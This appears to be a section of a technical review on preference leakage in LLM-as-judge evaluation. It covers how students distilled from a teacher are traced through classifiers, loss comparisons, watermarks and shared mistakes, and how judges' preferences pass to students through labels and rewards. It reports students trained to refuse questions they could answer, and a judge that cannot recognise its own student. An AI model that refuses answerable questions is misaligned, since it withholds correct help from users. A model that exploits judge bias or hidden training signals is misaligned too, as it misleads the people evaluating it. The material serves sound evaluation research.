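Li and colleagues tested whether judges could recognize answers from their students, the models trained on the judges' synthetic data. In one test, a judge was given a question and one answer, and had to say whether its student had written the answer. In the other, it was given two answers and had to pick its student's. The team also trained BERT, a small language model often used to classify text, on 80% of the answers from three students, then tested whether it could identify which student wrote each of the remaining 20%.

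| Model | Task | One answer | Two answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Recognise its own student | 41.0% | 52.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | Recognise its own student | 53.2% | 44.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Recognise its own student | 41.8% | 29.8% |

BERT correctly identified which of three students wrote an answer 82.4% of the time, compared with about 33% for random guessing. The answers therefore contain enough information to tell the students apart, even though the judges didn't identify their own students' answers.

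Li and colleagues describe the judges' accuracy as close to random guessing. That description fits GPT-4o and Gemini in the two-answer test, where guessing gives 50%. In the other test, the score a judge could get by guessing depends on what share of the answers came from its own student. If the share was a third, a judge could score 67% by always answering no.

Llama's 29.8% accuracy is too far below 50% to be the result of guessing, unless the test was very small. Reversing all its choices would have given an accuracy of about 70%. Llama may have been able to tell the answers apart but attributed the better one to its own student. Its student won only about 40% of comparisons when Llama judged the Mistral students on AlpacaEval 2.0, so this habit alone would give an accuracy of about 40%, explaining roughly half of the shortfall from 50%. The order of the answers could also matter, if Llama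 tended to choose the first and its student's answer usually came second.

The judges had a harder task than BERT. BERT was trained on thousands of labelled examples, whereas the judges had none and had no record of teaching a student. To answer correctly, a judge would have to identify the features of its own writing, predict how a small model would imitate them, and recognise the result. A fairer comparison would give the judges labelled examples in the prompt, or test BERT without training it on the students' answers.

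A judge can also favour a style without recognising which model it comes from, by scoring certain features higher. Gemini identified its own student in 44.2% of pairs, yet of the three judges it showed the strongest preference for its own students. Removing style from the answers also reduced the disagreement between Gemini and GPT-4o. Asking a judge whether it recognises a student therefore can't rule out preference leakage.

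BERT isn't a ready-made detector either, because it was trained on answers already labeled by student and could only assign each answer to one of those three students. Its accuracy shows that the students differ from each other after learning from different teachers, but not that each resembles its own teacher. Testing that requires training a classifier on the teachers' text and then using it to match students to teachers.

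### Patterns of grammar

In *Who Taught You That?*, Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues (2025) ran such a test. They trained GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on the outputs of five open teacher models: Llama 3 8B and 70B, Mistral 7B, Mixtral and Gemma 2 9B. The tasks were summarising text, answering questions and following general instructions from the Alpaca collection.

The obvious ways of matching a student to its teacher failed. Students' answers weren't reliably closest to their own teacher's in wording or meaning, and a classifier based on similarity alone did hardly better than chance. A student's text also wasn't always most predictable to its own teacher. For example, the film-review summaries written by Gemma's student were much less predictable to Gemma than to other teachers.

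This seems to conflict with Awuni and colleagues' finding that judges assigned higher probabilities to text from their own model families. But that text came from full-sized models, whereas the teachers here read a weak student's imitation. The probability a model assigns also depends on how predictable the text is in general and how confident the model usually is, so raw values from different models are hard to compare.

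Grammar was more informative. Wadhwa and colleagues labelled each word with its part of speech and collected the most common sequences of four labels, such as determiner, adjective, noun, preposition. A simple classifier then used these patterns to match students to teachers. It was right 51% to 71% of the time across seven datasets, compared with 20% for guessing. (The text of the study gives slightly different figures for some datasets than its table of results.)

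On the Alpaca instructions, which are the closest to the preference leakage experiments, a classifier based on grammar patterns was right 55% of the time, compared with 56% for one based on short word sequences and 51% for BERT. BERT did much better on Li and colleagues' three students, partly because it had fewer models to choose from and had already been trained on text by the students themselves. The GPT-2 students are also much weaker than Mistral 7B, so they may have retained less of their teachers' style.

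The method needs only text, so it can in principle be used on closed models. But it always picks a teacher from its list, even if the real one isn't on it. Wadhwa and colleagues also warn that further fine-tuning or a mixture of teachers could obscure the patterns.

### Comparing a student with its earlier self

In *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026) avoid the problem with raw probabilities by measuring how a model has changed. They compare the student with a reference, either an earlier version of the same model or a closely related one. If the student learned from DeepSeek-R1, it should assign R1's text a higher probability than the reference does, and the difference should be larger than for text from other candidate teachers.

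For each prompt *x*, every candidate teacher writes an answer $y_k$. The score for candidate *k* is

$$f_k(x) = \ell_R(x, y_k) - \ell_S(x, y_k)$$

where $\ell_R$ and $\ell_S$ are the average losses per token of the reference and the student. A lower loss means that the model finds the text more probable. Suppose R1's answers have a loss of 1.2 under the reference and 0.9 under the student, while Llama's have losses of 0.8 and 0.7. The student finds Llama's text more probable, but R1 gets the higher score, 0.3 compared with 0.1, because its text gained more from training.

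Rawat and colleagues first trained their own students, using four base models, three teachers and two sets of prompts. They kept the 19 students that improved through training and used the method to identify each one's teacher from four candidates. It was right for all 19. Raw probability without a reference identified the right teacher for only 2 of the 7 students taught by Llama 3.3 70B and for none of the others. In a separate test, the right teacher ranked first after the student had trained on only 32 examples, although the training data contained nothing else.

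They then tested seven released models known to have learned from R1, with ten candidates. The method was again right every time when it could use R1's full reasoning, the long text R1 writes before its final answer, but it was never right when it had only the final answers.

The result shows that an auditor needs the kind of text the student learned from. The seven models had learned from R1's reasoning, so the final answers were a poor sample of their training data. Reasoning isn't always necessary, since the method identified Llama 3.3, which doesn't write separate reasoning, as the teacher of all seven of its students. But if a developer hides the teacher's reasoning, someone who extracted it anyway could train on text that the auditor can't obtain.

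Identifying a teacher is also easier when the auditor knows that the teacher is on the list of candidates. Otherwise, the auditor has to decide whether the student learned from any of them. Rawat and colleagues do this by requiring the top candidate's lead over the next one to exceed a threshold on two sets of prompts. The table shows the results for their own students, with the threshold set without using the student being tested.

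| Teacher | Writes reasoning | Correctly identified from the list | Passed the detection test |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | Yes | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Qwen3 8B | Yes | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | No | 7 of 7 | 1 of 7 |

Llama is the closest match to the teachers in *Preference Leakage*, but its lead over the next candidate was usually too small to count as evidence. Lowering the threshold isn't a simple fix. When the team set a lower threshold without any data from the teacher in question and took the real teacher off the list, the test wrongly identified another model as the teacher in 5 of 19 cases. The test did better on the seven released models, detecting six with no false identifications, but all seven had the same teacher.

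The method also needs a suitable reference model and the student's token probabilities, which many closed models don't provide. In one experiment, replacing an instruction-tuned reference model with its base model lowered the accuracy for students of GPT-OSS from 100% to zero. When a specialised prompt changed the style of Llama's answers, the method identified Llama as the teacher for only two of four students, or three of four when the team showed the candidate teachers examples of the student's writing.

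Detection is also harder with released models because the candidate teachers may have learned from each other. In results they call preliminary, Rawat and colleagues found signs that QwQ-32B learned from R1, and that R1 itself may have learned from OpenAI's o1 or an earlier QwQ model. An auditor looking for preference leakage would have to know whether any of the candidates is related to the judge, but may not need to identify the direct teacher, because leakage can pass through more than one generation.

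If the teacher is known, researchers can look for its influence sentence by sentence. *Where Did This Sentence Come From?* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2025) compares the probabilities that the teacher, the student before distillation and the distilled model assign to a sentence from the distilled model. It attributes the sentence to the teacher if the teacher assigns it a much higher probability than the original student does.

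They applied this method to three open reasoning models on new mathematics and science questions, and found that sentences from the teacher were most common near the start of a response. The method can't discover an unknown teacher, but it could help explain a judge's verdicts if researchers used it to check whether, among equally good answers, a related judge prefers those with more of these sentences.

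### Watermarks that survive training

The owner of a teacher model can make the model's text easier to trace by watermarking it. The owner uses a secret key to influence which word the model picks when several would fit. Readers don't notice the difference, but anyone with the key can test for it statistically. A student trained on enough of this text learns a faint version of the same pattern.

The existing test for closed students counts how often the student picks words that the watermark favours. Chang, Elsahar and colleagues (2026) developed a more sensitive test in *Watermark Basins*. They feed the student's text to a small separate model and calculate how that model's weights would have to change to make the text more probable. They do the same with text the teacher wrote under the real key and under 999 decoy keys. After removing the changes that ordinary models have in common, they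 rank the keys by how closely each one's changes match the student's.

If the student never learned from the watermarked text, the real key is no more likely to come first than any decoy, so it comes first by chance once in 1,000 tests. Chang and colleagues tried this on 1,200 students with 24 architectures. When the watermark depended on a window of one token, the new test detected 79% of them at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, compared with 29% for the older test. With a window of three tokens, the new test detected 45% and the older test 1.3%.

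Detection also depends on how much of the training data is watermarked. With a three-token window and a false-positive rate of 1%, the new test did no better than chance when 10% or less of the examples were watermarked, and detected over 90% of students when 75% were. Li and colleagues found preference leakage even when only 10% of the data came from one teacher, so a judge might favour a student that the watermark test fails to detect. The two results are only roughly comparable, because 10% was 3,000 answers in their experiment and 190 in the watermark experiment.

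Further training can also hide the watermark. Every student remained detectable after reinforcement learning, at a false-positive rate of 5%. But after extra fine-tuning on general reasoning data, the test caught only 3% of students with the one-token watermark, which is no better than chance. Detection also fell from 100% on questions similar to the students' mathematical training data to 11% on general chat. AlpacaEval's everyday requests might therefore be poorly suited to detecting a watermark from mathematical training data.

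Chang and colleagues report that Anthropic puts watermarks in text from Claude models released since August 2026. Anthropic could test whether a student was trained on their text, but anyone else would need its help. Watermarking also can't trace text that a teacher generated before its owner introduced the watermark.

### Dependence without a named teacher

All of these methods start from at least one suspected teacher. Kuai, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias*, instead test whether two models make the same mistakes more often than independent models would. Like the similarity measure of Goel and colleagues, this needs no information about training. It also takes the difficulty of each question into account, since even unrelated models tend to fail together on hard ones:

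$$\text{BEI}_w(i,j) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} a_t^{\,w}\,\big(Y_{i,t}\,Y_{j,t} - p_{i,t}\,p_{j,t}\big)$$

The sum runs over *T* questions. $Y_{i,t}$ is 1 if model *i* gets question *t* wrong and 0 otherwise, and $p_{i,t}$ is how likely the model is to fail a question of that difficulty. The weight $a_t$ is the share of the other models that answer correctly, so a shared mistake on an easy question counts for more, and the exponent *w* controls how much more.

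For example, if two independent models each fail 5% of easy questions, they should both fail on about one question in 400. Ten joint failures in 400 would be good evidence that something connects them. A second measure is whether the models also choose the same wrong option, with more weight given to matches that are unlikely by chance.

Kuai and colleagues compared 18 models from six families. Judges that shared more mistakes with another model were more likely to endorse its answers too readily. The correlations for the two measures were 0.51 and 0.52 on MMLU-Pro questions, and 0.44 and 0.46 on a mathematics benchmark.

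This is useful evidence that a judge may not be independent, but it can't show that one model taught the other. The formula gives the same result whichever model comes first, and two models can share mistakes because they learned from the same websites or the same contaminated benchmark. It also needs questions with definite answers, such as those in mathematics, where Li and colleagues found the least preference leakage. A student that copies its judge's layout and tone but makes different mistakes would appear independent.

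### What each method requires

| Method | Access to the student | Knowledge of possible teachers | Help from the teacher's owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar patterns | Text | A list that includes the real teacher | None, if the teacher is open to queries |
| Comparison with an earlier version | Token probabilities and a suitable reference model | A list of candidates | None, if the text the student learned from is visible |
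| Sentence tracing | Token probabilities and the original student | The exact teacher | Token probabilities, unless the teacher's weights are public |
| Watermark test | Text | One suspected teacher | The secret key or a test run by the owner |
| Shared mistakes | Answers to questions with a known solution | None | None |

Even if an auditor correctly finds that a student model's teacher is related to its judge, that doesn't prove the student's score is too high. The auditor still has to check the judge's verdicts against an outside standard.

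## What does it mean for post-training that relies on distillation?

Developers usually know more than outside auditors about which teacher generated their training data, but preference leakage can still mislead them. Throughout post-training, the stage in which a model learns to follow instructions, they use judges to compare teachers, datasets and versions of the model, and keep whichever scores best. Preference leakage can therefore change which model a developer builds, in addition to giving a model the wrong rank on a leaderboard.

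A judge can also influence a student more directly, by labelling or scoring the answers the student learns from. Experiments from 2026 show that the student can pick up the judge's preferences and errors this way, but don't measure whether the judge then overrates that student.

### Which projects are exposed?

Li and colleagues looked for overlap between teachers and judges before they ran their experiments. Besides the three benchmarks that used GPT-4 as a judge and included models trained on GPT outputs, they list six studies from 2023 and 2024 in which the same model, or related ones, wrote training data and evaluated the result. The six studies include work on data selection, reinforcement learning from AI feedback, and Chinese sentence simplification.

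The list shows that the overlap occurs, but not how often. The team doesn't report how many studies it checked, or which model filled which role in each of the six. Developers also have more strong models to choose from than they did in 2023, so it is easier now to keep the two roles apart.

Some newer papers name the models in each role. *Polyglot Teachers* (Miranda, Vulić and Korhonen, 2026) compared ten teachers for training small models in languages other than English. The teachers included Gemma 3 27B, Llama 3.1 70B, Aya Expanse 32B and GPT-4o mini. The ten teachers generated over 1.4 million training examples, and the team trained 240 students on them. The judge was M-Prometheus 14B, built for multilingual evaluation, which rated the teachers' examples from 1 to 5 for qualities such as fluency.

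M-Prometheus rated the training data, while the students were tested on benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics and agreement with human preferences. A bias in its ratings could therefore make a teacher look better than it is, but it wouldn't raise a student's benchmark results. M-Prometheus wasn't one of the teachers, which rules out the closest relation, where the judge and the teacher are the same model. To rule out a looser relation, we would need to check which models its developers started from and whose text they trained it on.

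In another project, *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (Yue and Vance, 2026), one model was both teacher and judge. Yue and Vance trained small models to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". In some runs, Claude Sonnet 5.5 decided which answers earned a reward. Sonnet also helped measure the results by reviewing answers that didn't match the answer key, so it could have been too generous to the students it had trained. To check for this, Yue and Vance repeated the main comparisons with the answer key alone and had crowd workers label 200 items. The workers agreed with Sonnet on 93% of the 189 items they could settle.

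The dental-coaching study by DeShong and colleagues also used Claude models on both sides, but did so to test for bias. None of these projects shows how often developers of widely used models do the same.

### Matching the teacher's family to the student's

Miranda and colleagues recommend choosing a teacher from the student's family when teacher quality is unknown. They tested four base models with twelve teachers and averaged the results over Arabic, German and Indonesian. For three of the base models, a teacher from the same family ranked first or second. OLMo 3 7B Instruct, for example, was the second-best teacher for the OLMo student but the tenth-best for each of the other three students. The exception was Llama 3.1, for which the better of the two Llama teachers ranked eighth. They conclude that matching families helps only if the teacher is good at the target language, and suggest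 that it helps because models in a family split text into tokens in similar ways.

Part of the advantage may come from the teacher score, which combines the students' benchmark results with four measures of the training data. One of these measures is how predictable the teacher's answers are to the student's base model. Awuni and colleagues found that models assign about twice the probability per token to text from their own family. A teacher from the student's family would therefore tend to do well on this measure even if its data didn't produce a better student. Ranking the teachers by benchmark results alone would show how much of the advantage remains.

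Following the advice also makes it easier to end up with a judge related to both the teacher and the student. Suppose a developer trains a Qwen base model on a larger Qwen model's answers and has a third Qwen model judge the result. The judge is related to the teacher, so preference leakage could raise the student's score. It is also related to the student, so it could favour habits the student had before it was trained on the teacher's answers.

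Li and colleagues trained students from outside the judges' families, so the students' scores don't show how large the bias would be if a judge were related to both the student and its teacher. DeShong and colleagues found no clear preference when a Qwen judge scored a Qwen student, but that student had learned from Claude. A Qwen teacher would instead reinforce the student's Qwen style. Still, the bias from a related student and the bias from a related teacher might not simply add up, because the judge could be responding to the same features in both cases.

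### A hypothetical choice between two teachers

A developer that can afford only one full-sized training run might first train two small trial models, one on GPT-4o's answers and one on Gemini's, and ask GPT-4o to compare them. For the full run, it would use the teacher whose student wins more than half of the comparisons.

Suppose the win rates given by GPT-4o and Gemini differ by 18 points for these students, as they did in the main preference leakage experiment, and that both judges are equally biased. Each judge then adds about 9 points to its own student's win rate. The table shows the results when GPT-4o is the judge.

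| True win rate of GPT-4o's student | Win rate according to GPT-4o | Teacher chosen | Better teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 38% | 47% | Gemini | Gemini |
| 43% | 52% | GPT-4o | Gemini |
| 48% | 57% | GPT-4o | Gemini |
| 53% | 62% | GPT-4o | GPT-4o |

The developer makes the wrong choice whenever the true win rate is between 41% and 50%. The damage is limited, since at worst the developer selects a student that loses 59% of its comparisons with the other one. A larger test set wouldn't prevent this mistake, because it would reduce the standard error but not the 9-point bias. With 805 questions, the standard error of a win rate is already at most about 1.8 points.

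How often the developer chooses the wrong teacher depends on how much the teachers differ. If the true win rate is equally likely to be anywhere from 30% to 70%, the developer chooses wrongly about 22% of the time. If it is always between 45% and 55%, GPT-4o's student always comes out ahead, and the developer's choice is no better than chance. A related judge is therefore least useful for choosing between recipes that perform similarly, which is when a developer most needs a precise test.

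The assumption that both judges are equally biased also matters. Compared with Llama 3.3 as an outside judge, GPT-4o added 5.6 points to its Mistral student's win rate against Gemini's, and Gemini added 12.7 points to its own student's. With those biases, GPT-4o would wrongly select its own student when that student's true win rate was between about 44% and 50%, and Gemini would do so between about 37% and 50%.

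### How repeated selection could compound the error

Post-training involves many such choices. After picking a teacher, a developer may use the same judge to choose the data mixture, the filter that removes bad examples, and the final checkpoint. Small losses could add up if each choice favours the judge's preferences over quality.

Suppose that each new version truly wins only 45% of comparisons with the one before, but the judge prefers it in 54%, so the developer keeps it. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of paired contests, the odds multiply across steps, so after five steps the final version would win only about 27% of comparisons with the original.

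This can happen only if the bias keeps growing. Let $s_k$ be the quality of version *k* and $b_k$ the judge's bias in its favour, both measured in log-odds (the logarithm of wins divided by losses). The developer keeps a new version when

$$s_{k+1} + b_{k+1} > s_k + b_k$$

Adding up this inequality over *n* steps gives

$$s_0 - s_n < b_n - b_0$$

The total loss of quality is therefore always smaller than the total increase in bias. A developer who switches to a related teacher once raises the bias only once. Later versions all learn from the same teacher, so when the judge compares them, its bias mostly cancels. With a one-off bias of 9 points, the final version would still win at least 41% of comparisons with the original, no matter how many rounds of selection followed.

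The five-step example would require much more bias than that. By the end, the judge would have to prefer the final version to an equally good first version in 86% of comparisons, a far larger bias than any Li and colleagues measured. The bias could still grow by smaller amounts, for example if the developer gradually increased the related teacher's share of the training data. It could grow further if the developer generated thousands of answers and trained only on those the judge scored highest, since this would select for anything the judge overrates.

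Choosing a teacher related to the judge can also affect later models. Developers sometimes use a finished student as the next model's teacher, and the second-generation students in *Preference Leakage* scored about as high as the first. A developer that stopped using GPT-4o as a teacher could still be training new models on GPT-4o's style.

### Training on answers, labels or examples

Li and colleagues compared SFT with two other ways to use a teacher, again with Mistral 7B as the student and with GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash as both teachers and judges.

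| Method | What the teacher supplies | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | Answers to 30,000 prompts | 28.7% | 18.4% | 23.6% |
| DPO | Labels for pairs of answers | 7.7% | 2.7% | 5.2% |
| Examples in the prompt | Four answers | −4.2% | −1.1% | −2.7% |

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on pairs of answers, one labelled better and the other worse. For a prompt *x* with better answer $y^+$ and worse answer $y^-$, it minimises

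$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(y^+|x)}{\pi_0(y^+|x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y^-|x)}{\pi_0(y^-|x)}\right)$$

Here $\pi$ is the probability the student assigns to an answer and $\pi_0$ is the probability it assigned before DPO. The function $\sigma$ converts any number into a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ controls how far the student moves from its starting point. The loss falls as the better answer becomes more probable relative to the worse one.

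In this experiment, the teachers only picked the better of two answers, so neither student was trained to imitate text its teacher had written. The team first fine-tuned Mistral on human-written examples, then collected two answers to each instruction in a sample from UltraFeedback. GPT-4o labelled the pairs for one student and Gemini labelled them for the other.

Li and colleagues attribute the lower score to the training method, citing earlier evidence that training on pairs leads to less memorisation than SFT. But the teacher also contributed less in DPO, where it chose one answer from each pair instead of writing the answers itself, as it did in SFT. The two DPO students also shared their human-written training data, so their answers were probably more similar, giving the judges fewer differences to disagree about.

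The result therefore doesn't show that DPO is safe in general, because developers can also run it on pairs in which the teacher wrote the better answer. The student then learns from the teacher's text much as it does in SFT. Testing DPO on teacher-written answers, and SFT on the best of the student's own answers as picked by the teacher, would separate the effect of the training method from the effect of who wrote the answers.

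For the last row of the table, the team put four of the teacher's answers, with their instructions, in the model's prompt at test time instead of training it on the teacher's data. The negative score means that the judges favored the model given their own examples slightly less, but it is too close to zero to mean much. Four examples may also be too few to convey the teacher's style, since the SFT students were trained on 30,000 answers.

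### When the judge supplies the training signal

A judge can influence a student through DPO labels without writing any of its training text. It can also do so through reinforcement learning, in which the student writes several answers, the judge scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. Two studies used artificial preferences to test what such feedback passes on to a student. *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues, 2026) studied labels, and *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Choi, 2026) studied scores. The table lists them with the question-answering experiments of Yue and Vance and the earlier finding that students pick up a teacher's values from ordinary task data.

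| Study | Source of the training signal | Students | What reached the students | Transfer to another model family |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magistrali and colleagues | Labels from Qwen 2.5 7B | Qwen 2.5 7B | A preference for an animal | Not tested |
| Kim and Choi | Scores from the student's own base model | Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen3 1.7B | A slight preference for an animal or a manner of answering | Not detected |
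| Yue and Vance | Verdicts from judges such as Qwen3.5 9B | Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B | Refusal to answer certain kinds of question | Yes |
| *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* | Task answers from Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen3 1.7B and OLMo 2 1B | A leaning towards one group's opinions | Yes |

These experiments measured changes in the students' behaviour. They didn't measure preference leakage, because none of them tested whether a related judge scores the changed students higher than an unrelated judge does.

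### Preferences passed on through labels and scores

Magistrali and colleagues used two copies of Qwen 2.5 7B, one as the student and one as the judge. The student continued sequences of numbers, which have no obvious connection to animals. The judge had a system prompt stating that it loved cats, lions or pandas. For each of five continuations *c*, the team calculated how much this prompt raised the probability that the judge assigned to it:

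$$\Delta s(c) = \log p_{\text{biased}}(c) - \log p_{\text{neutral}}(c)$$

The team labelled the continuation with the highest value as the better answer and the one with the lowest as the worse. They trained one student on these labels and another on the same labels reversed, then asked both to name their favourite animal from a list of five. For most training methods and animals, the student with the normal labels gave the judge's favourite a higher probability than the other student did in 68% to 98% of the questions. The exceptions were all for pandas, where the figure was only 42% to 52% with some methods.

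A second round of SFT on the preferred sequences increased the effect for all three animals, but a second round of DPO generally weakened it. The abstract's statement that the effect strengthens over repeated rounds of training therefore holds for SFT but not generally for DPO.

The judge also had an unusually direct influence, because the labels came from its internal probabilities, whereas most judges write out a verdict. When the judge wrote out its verdicts and its bias still came only from the system prompt, the two students did not differ significantly. A judge that had acquired its bias through training had more effect, but the results were inconsistent.

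Kim and Choi tested scores instead of labels, using group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common reinforcement learning method. The student makes eight attempts at each prompt, and GRPO converts the judge's score $r_i$ for each attempt into

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma_r}$$

where $\bar{r}$ is the mean of the eight scores and $\sigma_r$ is their standard deviation. Training makes attempts with a positive $A_i$ more probable and the others less so. A judge can therefore influence the student through small differences between attempts, even if it scores all eight highly.

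The students wrote lists of numbers or invented words, and each judge was the student's own base model with an added preference for one animal. Kim and Choi compared pairs of students whose judges preferred different animals. They found a reliable shift towards the judge's animal in 17 of 46 combinations of student, judge, type of text and animal pair. In two of these combinations, they removed the difference between the two judges' scores from the reward, and the shift disappeared.

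The effects were small. A typical one changed the relative probability of the two animals' names by about 7%, and the animal that students named in free answers changed in only two combinations. Neither change remained significant after correction for the number of tests. Judges that favored harsh or rude answers also shifted how some Qwen students described themselves, by up to one percentage point on forced-choice questions.

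The results also depended on which model was the judge. Kim and Choi detected no transfer from judges in the other model family, or from 8-billion-parameter judges, even those in the student's own family. Sharing a family was therefore not enough for this kind of hidden signal to transfer. These judges' scores did contain the preference, but they favoured different attempts, which didn't move this student in the same direction.

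### Errors about a whole kind of question

The judges in Yue and Vance's experiments had no artificial preference and passed errors on to students from other families. The students earned 1 point for an answer the judge accepted, nothing for one it rejected, and half a point for saying "I don't know". At the usual threshold, the Qwen3.5 9B judge accepted so many wrong answers that its students never learned to abstain. The team therefore also tested stricter thresholds. The strictest accepted only 35% of the untrained student's answers.

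At that threshold, the Llama student stopped answering nearly all questions about the capitals of former states such as Yugoslavia and the Ottoman Empire. Before training, it could name 187 of these capitals. Afterward, it refused 98% of them, although none had appeared in training. It kept answering questions about present-day capitals. When the team blocked the phrase "I don't know", it gave the right answer for 94% of the capitals it had refused, which shows that training had not erased the knowledge.

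A handful of verdicts caused the refusals. Of the 750 training questions, only twelve were about a former state whose capital the student answered correctly, and the judge rejected eleven of those answers. It gave "Rome" a 96% probability of being the right capital of the Roman Republic, for example, but the strict threshold was above 98%. To confirm the cause, Yue and Vance copied the judge's verdicts at a more lenient threshold and changed only those twelve. Llama refused 5% of the unseen former-state capitals when all twelve were accepted and 90% when all twelve were rejected.

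Errors about single answers hardly spread to new questions. On the training questions, a judge rewarded its own student's wrong answers 34 percentage points more often than other judges did. On new questions the difference was only 3 points, because the student had memorised the wrong training answers without learning a general rule.

The form of an answer did spread to new questions: when a grader rewarded long answers, the student wrote longer answers to those questions in all eight runs. This result is the closest to preference leakage, because related judges seem to respond to style and format. It suggests that a student could learn which styles its judge scores highly from rewards alone, without seeing any of the judge's writing. The change isn't always superficial, though. After training with an OLMo judge, Llama answered one set of questions in full sentences and got right a third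 of those it had previously got wrong.

### Why the same judge would miss the error

Yue and Vance measured their students against an answer key and Sonnet's review, so they could see what the students had lost. The judge that caused the loss would probably have missed it. At the strictest threshold, the OLMo judge rejected 84% of Llama's correct answers about former states. Suppose one student answers 100 such questions correctly and another replies "I don't know" to all of them:

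| Student | True reward | Reward from the OLMo judge |
|---|---|---|
| Answers all 100 correctly | 100 | 16 |
| Refuses all 100 | 50 | 50 |

The judge would, by its own standard, rate the student that refuses well above the one that knows the answers. This is inferred from the published rejection rate, since the team didn't run such an evaluation, and it depends on the threshold. The Qwen judge would have accepted "Rome" at the usual threshold of 50%, so a developer that trained with a strict threshold and tested with a lenient one might notice the problem.

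Overall figures can also hide it. Per 100 new questions, students trained with a judge withheld 25.5 answers they knew, compared with 26.6 for students trained with random rejections, which were set so that both groups abstained equally often. But the judge-trained students concentrated their refusals on certain kinds of question, which a single accuracy or refusal rate doesn't show.

Different judges can also share the error. On one question set, when one of four judges from different developers rejected a correct answer, at least two of the other three also rejected it 76% to 88% of the time. Training with a majority vote of five judges still made the two students refuse to name 85% and 95% of the former-state capitals they knew. This fits Goel and colleagues' finding that models from different developers make similar mistakes.

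Apart from one attempt at a task about refusals, the experiments cover only short factual questions. Letters and advice have no answer key to show what the student had lost, so an error shared by student and judge would be harder to find. But judges may not pass on errors about whole categories in such tasks. In the refusal task, the judges' rejections weren't concentrated in particular categories.

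### Values inherited from task answers

Students can also inherit opinions, as those in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* did in every comparison. Their teachers were pairs of Llama 3.1 8B models whose survey answers leaned towards opposite groups, such as Democrats and Republicans. Each teacher answered 5,000 questions from one of three ordinary benchmarks, and the researchers measured the transfer as

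$$\Delta_{\text{pref}} = \text{Agr}(S^+) - \text{Agr}(S^-)$$

where Agr is the share of a student's survey answers that match the first group, out of those that match either group. $S^+$ is the student whose teacher leaned towards that group, and $S^-$ is the student whose teacher leaned the other way. A positive difference means that the students took on their teachers' leanings.

The answer format can't explain all of the transfer, which also occurred with lettered options and with written solutions to mathematics problems. But in one benchmark, the teachers answered with option numbers, the same format as the survey, so a student might have learned to favor certain numbers rather than an opinion.

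A developer that evaluates such a student with its teacher could miss the change, because the teacher has the same leaning. Even if the developer finds it, more training may not remove it. The researchers tried to correct Llama models that they had trained directly on one-sided opinions. A second round of SFT on balanced data brought every model close to neutral, but DPO on balanced data left most of the leaning in place. For some models, training that included GRPO didn't restore the balance with any mixture of opinions. If inherited leanings behave the same way, they could persist through the DPO and GRPO stages that often follow SFT.

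## Which remedies have been tested against it?

A developer can deal with a related judge by correcting its verdicts or by replacing it with an unrelated one. Li and colleagues tried five corrections, and only one clearly reduced the bias they measured. Several 2026 studies used unrelated judges instead, but none measured how much preference leakage this prevented.

### Five corrections to a GPT-4 judge

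Li and colleagues tested the corrections on GPT-4, a model from 2023, using existing collections of human verdicts. They measured Error Bias, which is how much more often the judge errs in favour of a target model (here GPT-4) than against it.

| Method | What changes | Error Bias |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | Nothing | 17.8 |
| Warning | The prompt tells the judge to avoid self-preference | 18.3 |
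| Step-by-step reasoning | The judge writes out its reasoning before the verdict | 15.6 |
| Paraphrasing | A model rewords the prompts or answers before judging | 18.7 |
| Single correction | One adjustment applies to every verdict | 20.7 |
| Context-dependent correction | Each kind of comparison has its own adjustment | 7.3 |

The study gives no margins of error, so any change of less than 3 points could be chance. Only the context-dependent correction changed the result by more than that.

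The warning may have failed because a judge can favour its student's style without recognising it, which makes an instruction to avoid self-preference hard to follow.

Step-by-step reasoning has made some newer judges agree more often with people. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) compared nine ways to reduce bias, using human verdicts on 400 pairs of MT-Bench answers. Reasoning raised Claude Sonnet 4's agreement with those verdicts by 7.3 percentage points. Combining reasoning with a scoring rubric and with judging each pair in both orders raised agreement by 11.5 points for Claude and 7.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The gains for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro were smaller and not statistically significant. Even when a judge agrees more with people, its remaining errors could still favour a related student.

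### Why a single correction can backfire

The single correction uses a held-out set of comparisons to estimate how much the judge favours the target, then shifts every later verdict by that amount. A shift against the target can only turn verdicts for it into verdicts against it, so it can't raise Error Bias. But Error Bias rose from 17.8 to 20.7, which suggests that the correction shifted verdicts towards the target, unless the verdicts also changed for some other reason.

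This could happen if the target is much stronger than the other model. Suppose people prefer the target's answer in 100 of 120 comparisons. The judge wrongly rejects the target in 10 of those 100, an error rate of 10%, and wrongly picks it in 6 of the other 20, an error rate of 30%. Its Error Bias is 20 points, even though it picked the target only 96 times, fewer than people did. A correction that raised the judge's total to match people's would give the target more wins and increase the Error Bias further.

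### How the context-dependent correction works

Li and colleagues describe this method in words and give no formula. One standard way to do it has four steps:

1. Collect comparisons that involve the target, and have people pick the better answer in each.
2. Sort the comparisons by context, such as letters and programs.
3. For each context, find the shift that makes the judge's average probability for the target equal the share of comparisons that the target won with people.
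4. Subtract that shift from the judge's verdict on each new comparison of the same kind.

The subtraction uses log-odds, so the result is always a valid probability:

$$\ln\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \ln\frac{p}{1-p} - b_c$$

Here *p* is the judge's probability that the target's answer is better, *p*′ is the corrected probability, and $b_c$ is the shift for context *c*.

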